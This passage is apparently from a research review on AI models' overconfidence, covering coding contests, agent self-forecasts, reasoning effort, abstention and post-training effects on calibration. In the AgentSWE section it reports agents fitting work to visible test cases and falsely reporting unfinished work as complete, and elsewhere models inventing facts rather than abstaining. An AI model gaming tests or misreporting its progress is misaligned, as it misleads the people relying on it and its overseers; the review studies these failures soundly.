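The score of zero on hard problems is out of date. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which tracks published scores, lists ratings of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2176 for GPT-5. By the formula above, a rating of 2887 gives a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 5% chance of solving one rated 3400. On the easier original LiveCodeBench of Jain and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 90.5%.

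Live contests show the same progress. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the students' five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest. Willison reports that OpenAI's system could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) entered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved 10, enough for second place among the university teams. No human team solved one of those 10, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

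A year later, the AI system Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI, beating the top human score of 498.27, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026). The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

These problems were new to the models, and some were extremely hard, so the results are good evidence of ability. However, they don't include the models' stated confidence.

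### How a wrong program passes its tests

Suppose a task asks for the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list. A model writes a program that adds the numbers from left to right, resets the running total to zero whenever it turns negative, and returns the highest total reached, counting the initial zero. The task comes with the first two tests in this table, and the third is hidden.

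| List | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −2, 5, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| −3, −1 (hidden) | −1 | 0 |

The program fails on any list with only negative numbers, because it starts from zero and never goes below it. Both visible tests pass.

How much should passing them raise the model's confidence? If a right program always passes, then

P(right | passes) = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong) × P(passes | wrong))

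Suppose the model's programs are correct 40% of the time on tasks like this one. If half of its wrong programs would also pass the visible tests, a pass should raise its confidence from 40% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57%. If only one wrong program in 20 would pass, a pass should raise it to 93%. A model that states 95% confidence after every pass would be nearly calibrated with the stricter tests and overconfident by 38 points with the weaker ones.

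Passing tests are even weaker evidence of correctness when an agent has repeatedly repaired its program. An agent that keeps editing until the visible tests pass will nearly always produce a passing program, whether it has fixed the underlying mistake or only the cases in those tests. Tests that the model writes itself can also contain the same mistake as the program. If the model misreads the problem as requiring zero for a list of negative numbers, it will write a test that checks for zero, and the incorrect program will pass.

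The model could check its program better by writing a second, slower one that tries every possible run of neighbouring numbers, and comparing the two programs' answers on random lists. If each list has three nonzero numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, one list in eight contains only negatives on average, so 20 lists would have a 93% chance of exposing the error. Zheng and colleagues describe o4-mini doing this kind of check when it has access to tools.

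They suspect that such access accounts for much of the difference between their rating for o4-mini and OpenAI's. At medium effort, the model's rating rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten, still about 400 points below the 2719 that OpenAI reported with tools and multiple attempts. Without tools, the high-effort version made an unusually large number of compilation errors. Their suggested explanations include that training had encouraged confident guesses and that the model had learned to rely on a compiler to catch its mistakes, but they tested neither.

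Ginsburg gives a more direct comparison for a smaller Nemotron model on the 2025 IOI problems. Further training raised its score from 130 to 291 points, and a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions raised it to 468. Feedback clearly helps models write better programs, but it doesn't necessarily make their confidence more accurate.

### Forecasts before and during a task

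Barkan and colleagues studied this question on two public tests, both available before the newest of their models came out. The first was BigCodeBench, the set of 1,140 short Python tasks on which they compared predicted with actual success. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate. Most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but newer and more capable models were not generally better at it. Among the Claude models, however, overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise, though most still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

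The experiment with simulated contracts also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers in a row, and the experimenters chose the tasks so that it could solve half of them on average. It learned the result of every contract it accepted, and the prompt told it to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts, the ideal share, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

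Sonnet's AUROC did not rise, so its improvement came mainly from turning down more work. After eight rounds, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

The experiment closest to everyday programming used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported fault in an existing software project. The agents could run commands and Python code up to 70 times, and gave a new probability of success after each use. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned about the task. For most of the ten models, they didn't:

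- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.
- Only four models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after their first step.
- Reasoning models did no better than the others on either measure, and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. It then rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail, and the advantage disappeared. Partial successes, such as a passing test, may have made the agents overconfident. However, the experimenters did not vary the test results, so the cause could also be something else that builds up over a long task.

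### Reviews of finished patches

Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on harder tasks. They had three agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. Fresh copies of each agent's model then estimated the chance of success at different stages. Some saw only the task, while others saw the finished patch (the set of code changes), and some of these were told to look for bugs first.

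| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted from the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC from the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

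The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were so few successes, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The overconfidence is far too large to be sampling error. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

One patch that failed was supposed to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an extra identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked right and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and noticed that a later function would drop the field before returning the result.

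Some of the improvement from telling models to look for bugs came from a general drop in confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally on successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points), and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates would have produced better calibration. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the instruction helped both models distinguish successful patches from failed ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

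Estimates made during the work show even more clearly how calibration can improve by accident. Opus 4.5's average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. At some point in the second half it must have passed 27%, the actual success rate, where its overconfidence would have been zero. But its confidence had fallen about equally on successes and failures, and its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

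Asking several models would not have fixed the overconfidence. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether the agent would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

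The study's reviewers could read files but not run anything, so the results don't apply directly to agents that test their patches. Although SWE-bench Pro dates from 2025, its tasks come from existing projects, whose fixes may have been in the training data, so the problems may not have been new to the models. The study also included only one model from each developer, so it offers no comparison between generations.

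### Agents in the second half of 2026

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies how well agents manage their working time. Its preliminary experiments used ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write its own version from scratch, without the internet. The experiments compared the agents' scores for their own work with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their work about 20 points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol also rated its work too high, but Opus 5 mostly rated its work too low.

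Higher accuracy may explain why Anthropic's newer model, Opus 5, no longer seemed overconfident like its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In the same set of preliminary studies, Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the hidden tests on average, and Opus 5 passed 97%. Opus 4.8's figures imply that it estimated its own score at about 85%. If Opus 5 had given itself the same estimate, it would have been underconfident without any change in its judgement. This is only a possibility, because the runs were set up differently. The tasks also involved copying programs that already existed.

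Stated confidence also remains a weak guide to which individual runs have failed. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for a coding agent's stated confidence on the older SWE-bench tasks, compared with 0.77 for a small separate model trained to predict failure from the agent's output. *A-ProS* (2026) reports calibration errors of 44 and 50 points for two models on 200 Codeforces contest problems, but these figures measure the models' confidence in their debugging hints to another model, not in their own programs.

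On larger tasks, the evidence of overconfidence comes from what agents claim to have finished. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents to specification and tested the results on cases the builders had not seen. The strongest builders averaged only 19.1 when creating an agent and 31.6 when editing one. They often fitted their work to the cases they could see, and some reported completing work when their own records showed they had not.

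*sudo L7* (2026) set 60 tasks that require the judgement of a senior engineer. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2% of attempts passed, 20 points more than Fable 5.1. The leaderboard gives pass rates and no confidence figures, but two cases show how differently agents can report on their work. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. The tests could not show whether the new code was needed, only that it worked. In the other, a Claude Sonnet model was asked to make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. It fixed the one real bug it found, added checks to expose the remaining problems, and listed what it could not fix without the actual data.

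## Whether longer reasoning makes models surer of wrong answers, 2025 to 2026

Several of the coding agents that Barkan and colleagues studied grew more confident as they worked on tasks they went on to fail. Researchers have found evidence that reasoning models can do the same as they write out a chain of thought, perhaps because each new step can seem to support an early mistake. They have also found evidence that a model can discover the mistake and become less sure.

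Some studies compared reasoning models with chat models, which shows the effect of training a model to reason. Others ran one reasoning model at several levels of effort, which shows the effect of letting it think for longer. The results are mostly favourable for reasoning training but mixed for longer thinking.

### Reasoning models compared with chat models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered six sets of 1,000 questions, two on general facts and four with multiple-choice questions on maths and other subjects. After solving each question, the model considered how sure it was and chose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The reasoning model did better on every measure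 of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy does not explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, these three reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts but had better calibration and discrimination:

| Chat model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
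| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 24.6 → 20.9 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 30.2 → 28.8 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

If these models were overconfident in every confidence range, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their expected calibration error (ECE). On that assumption, the reasoning models' average confidence was 7 to 13 points lower than the chat models', though they were still overconfident by about 20 to 30 points.

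Yoon and colleagues also report a large improvement for Qwen3, which can answer with or without thinking. Comparing the same model in both modes should be the cleanest comparison, but the figures for Qwen3's thinking mode match those of another model, QwQ, to three decimal places on all six tests. One set was probably copied by mistake.

To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, then asked R1-Distill-Qwen again for its answer and confidence. Removing detours and abandoned approaches, leaving only the steps that led to the answer, raised the ECE on trivia questions from 4 to 16 points and lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.73. Removing only phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" made the model more overconfident, raising the ECE to 11 points, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with the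 AUROC rising to 0.84.

Chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 15 to 3 points. But adding the word "Wait" to make reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point did not reliably improve their calibration.

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found a similar benefit on puzzles with many solutions, such as listing every timetable that avoids a clash. They compared a model's confidence in its list with the share of valid solutions it had found. The chat models had ECEs above 78 points. The reasoning models' ECEs were at least 18 points lower, and o4-mini's was below 10. When the researchers interrupted a model after more rounds of reflection, its list was more complete and its confidence was lower. But in thinking mode, the small model Qwen3-8B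 still found only 10% of the valid timetables and had an ECE of 77 points.

### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six chat models. Across the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on easier science questions.

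Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, US life tables give the correct probability:

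P(right) = P(k − r ≤ age at death ≤ k + r | sex, age reached)

A guess at a newborn's age at death to within a year will almost certainly be wrong, while a guess to within 20 years for an 80-year-old man will almost certainly be right.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
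| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 points | 0.73 points |

Difficulty here is 100% minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. A model that never changed its stated confidence would become about one point more overconfident for each point of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points per point of difficulty, while DeepSeek R1's rose the least, by 0.05.

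Averaged over all 11 models, confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so a model that is overconfident on a very hard exam may be underconfident on an easy one.

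LifeEval's results for reasoning models need some caution. The reasoning and chat models were not matched pairs, and most of the reasoning models were newer. A model that has memorized the life tables can also calculate the right confidence, which is a different skill from detecting a mistake in its own proof, where no table gives the chance of being wrong.

### More effort from the same model

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised the two models' average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points compared with low effort. If the models were overconfident and their confidence had not changed, their ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8 points, so their confidence probably rose by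 about 5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly at every level of effort. Between low and high effort, the ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because all these answers were wrong, the models' confidence in their mistakes rose by the same amounts. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

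As with exam questions chosen because models had failed them, looking only at wrong answers makes almost any model seem overconfident. This apparent overconfidence can even grow with effort while the model stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at two levels of effort, and everything it gets right at low effort it also gets right at high effort:

| | Low effort | High effort |
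|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers | 50 | 80 |
| Overconfidence on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence on the 20 questions it always gets wrong | 50 points | 80 points |

The model solves 30 more questions at high effort, so its higher confidence is justified. But it cannot identify the 20 answers that are still wrong, so its confidence in those rises too.

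This effect may explain part of Mei and colleagues' findings on wrong answers, particularly on GPQA, where accuracy rose most. It cannot explain the SimpleQA result, where calibration worsened across all answers, right and wrong. Across all their tests, the share of answers given at 90–95% confidence grew with reasoning effort, while the accuracy of those answers fell.

Longer reasoning has no consistent effect on overconfidence in newer models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. For each estimate, the model gave a range it was 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Higher effort widened the ranges somewhat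 overall, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often.

The choice of model mattered more than the effort level. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true answer 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Some comparisons between effort levels were unfair because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek's model used up its allowance on thinking and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. The questions it did answer tended to be easier.

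On forecasting questions, *QuantSightBench* (2026) reports that higher effort generally improved such ranges, though GPT-5.1 gained little.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the most negative conclusion, but their experiment tests the question only indirectly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess the confidence labels (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given 300 statements in United Nations climate reports, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its guesses were 6% too high on average with no thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On a similar task about cancer hazards, the bias rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

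These figures show that Gemini came to overrate the experts' confidence. They do not show how sure it was of its own guesses, since it might choose "very high" while thinking that label only slightly more likely than "high". Its accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

### Answering instead of abstaining

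A model can also show overconfidence by answering when it should say it doesn't know. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought about factual questions. They told all but two of the models to answer only if sure. On SimpleQA, longer thinking raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It lowered the share by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

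Most of these changes came from how often the models abstained. Gpt-oss-20b had abstained at low effort on 95% of the questions it newly answered wrong. When Grok-3 mini avoided a wrong answer by thinking longer, it abstained in 93% of cases and answered correctly in the other 7%.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a scientist had received an honour. At low effort it abstained. At high effort it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details as it went, and gave the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They add that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens than at low effort, which weakens this evidence.

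Their theoretical argument is more convincing. A model cannot deduce an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from the question. If the model never learned the fact, longer reasoning cannot supply it and can only change whether the model guesses.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. Some questions rest on a false premise, and some maths and science problems lack the information needed to solve them.

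To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects their training had focused on, and often invented the missing information. Abstention also declined in Tülu 3, a separate series of models, after the training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

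The effect of longer thinking was less clear. When s1.1, one of the reasoning models, thought for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention did not improve on one maths set and got worse on another. Results for o1 at different effort levels were mixed.

The chains of thought often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In the AbstentionBench tests, instructing models to abstain in such cases helped, so part of the problem is a tendency to always give an answer.

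The doubts models express while reasoning are not a reliable warning of wrong answers either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models and found that training models to think makes them express uncertainty more often. But often this uncertainty was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common when it was right.

AbstentionBench did not collect probabilities from models, and its unanswerable questions differ from very hard ones, which have answers that a model may be able to find.

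### Why the findings differ

The benefit that Yoon and colleagues found and the harm that Mei and colleagues found are compatible if most of the benefit comes early. Considering one or two alternatives gives a model real evidence about its answer, but going over the same ground again adds little, and the model may still treat the repetition as support. This would explain why adding "Wait" did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues also note that turning thinking on can help even where more thinking brings no further improvement.

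The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the type of question. It improved calibration on GPQA and the timetable puzzles, where a model can derive or check an answer, but worsened it on SimpleQA, where the model has to remember the answer. AbstentionBench doesn't fit this pattern, because the reasoning models it tested did worse on maths too. Training that rewards definite answers is a more likely cause of that result than the length of the reasoning.

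Mei and colleagues published no AUROC for the different levels of effort, so their experiments provide little evidence about discrimination, and the 7-point rise in o3-mini's confidence in wrong answers is hard to interpret. If its confidence in right answers rose by 12 points over the same range, its confidence probably became a better guide to which answers to trust, but a rise of only 2 points would probably have made it a worse one.

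### Confidence before and after solving

Changing a model's reasoning effort changes its answers as well as its confidence. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separated the two effects by measuring confidence twice for the same answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it, then answered it and estimated the probability that their answer was right. Any change in calibration between the two estimates therefore comes from the confidence alone.

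| Model | Questions | ECE before → after (points) | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 19.5 → 19.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 38.1 → 31.5 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 48.3 → 28.6 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 7.1 → 7.7 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 18.8 → 10.8 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 34.1 → 47.2 | 0.77 → 0.70 |

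Claude's estimates improved most in maths. Its advance estimates were no better than chance at separating the problems it would solve from the rest, but its later ones separated them well. GPT-5.4's calibration improved most on logic puzzles, by 20 points, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. The model had probably lowered its confidence in both.

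On the same logic puzzles, Claude got worse on both measures. Kale suggests that the reasoning gave it false certainty. However, the experiment limited each output to 450 tokens, which is very short for a puzzle with many steps, so Claude may have been rating unfinished solutions. The results are therefore a poor guide to the effects of reasoning for thousands of tokens.

Mei and colleagues also gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When they told the copy to look for flaws in the reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers rated 90–95% likely to be right nearly doubled.

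Kale also tested both models on 201 questions about local events that native Marathi speakers had written from Marathi-language news. Both models were badly calibrated, but less so after answering. The ECE fell from 42 to 29 points for GPT-5.4 and from 38 to 26 for Claude. Neither model's AUROC rose above 0.62, so their confidence was still little help in picking out wrong answers.

Two annotators sorted 200 of the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Confidence in these answers generally fell after the models attempted the problems, whereas Mei and colleagues found the opposite with higher effort. But it remained far too high. For answers containing invented facts or misused theorems, it averaged 84% before the attempt and 76% after.

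## Explanations from training, and attempts to train better confidence, 2025 to 2026

One explanation for confident wrong answers is that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued this in September 2025, and a revised version of their paper appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Other researchers have measured how post-training affects models' confidence, and some have tried rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly.

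### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them cannot work them out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

They prove that for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model could avoid such errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly.

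Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it is unsure. The trouble, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

Answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" even when p is 1%. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest will therefore tend to keep one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA and SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

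### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t.

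With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper has a misprint that gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.

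Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the SAT, the American college entrance test, once had them. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in the instructions of the tests that developers already compete on, because developers could easily ignore a separate test of hallucination. Stating the threshold allows one model to do best at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to be cautious by the right amount. Researchers can also raise the threshold and see whether the model makes fewer errors, which tests its calibration without asking for a percentage.

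On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions. The last two columns show the results with their penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

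o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of the other model on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Either penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. Both models would still score lower than one that never answered, though they might have abstained more if the test had announced a penalty.

### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone won't eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no findable answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention.

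Another objection is that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too crude. A date that is off by a day loses as many points as a dangerous medical error, and a biography may contain dozens of claims of varying reliability. Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme ignores the size of an error, but defend it as a practical improvement on grading that has no separate category for "I don't know".

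A more serious problem is that the argument explains why models answer, but not why they state such high confidence. On HLE, a guess stated with 5% confidence gets the same accuracy score as the same guess stated with 95%. Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't encourage models to state their confidence accurately or to exaggerate it.

Telling models about a penalty may also change little by itself. When Wang and colleagues told ten models that wrong answers on HLE would lose points, they answered almost everything anyway. The proposal could still work, since developers might train models differently if the main tests penalized wrong answers. But Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training a model under both kinds of grading. The best support comes from experiments on training, such as AbstentionBench's finding that Tülu 3 abstained less after a stage that rewarded checkable answers.

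### Post-training and confidence in the model's own answers

Post-training also damaged calibration in recent open models, as it did in GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are post-trained to follow requests. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and used each model's token probabilities to measure its confidence in each option.

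Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the largest Llama model to 32 for the smallest Gemma. Adding the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised the ECE by another 2.7 points, so most of the total increase came from the training.

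The researchers then tested whether a model trusts an answer more when it appears to be the model's own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. The wording of the answer was the same. They measured confidence in three ways, and all three averages were higher when the answer was in the model's turn:

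| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "True" | 16 points | 10 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 18 points |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 26 points |

When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the extra confidence ranged from under 2 points for the largest Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. Similarly, Petrov and colleagues found that a model produced more false proofs when they edited the conversation so that it seemed to have proposed the false theorem itself.

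Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. The improvement in calibration should be read with caution because they showed all four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would therefore have reduced its ECE. They report no AUROC for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the remedy also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

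### Imitation compared with rewards

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) attribute overconfidence after post-training to the difference between learning by imitation and learning from rewards. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce example answers, while in reinforcement learning the model tries answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward.

Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Supervised training minimises

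−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward,

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always choosing A, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 70% of the time. This is good for accuracy but makes the probability useless as a measure of confidence.

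To test the idea, Xie and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B three kinds of further training on the same data: supervised training, GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning), and DPO (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The table shows averages over seven tests, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
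| Before further training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.81 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.79 |

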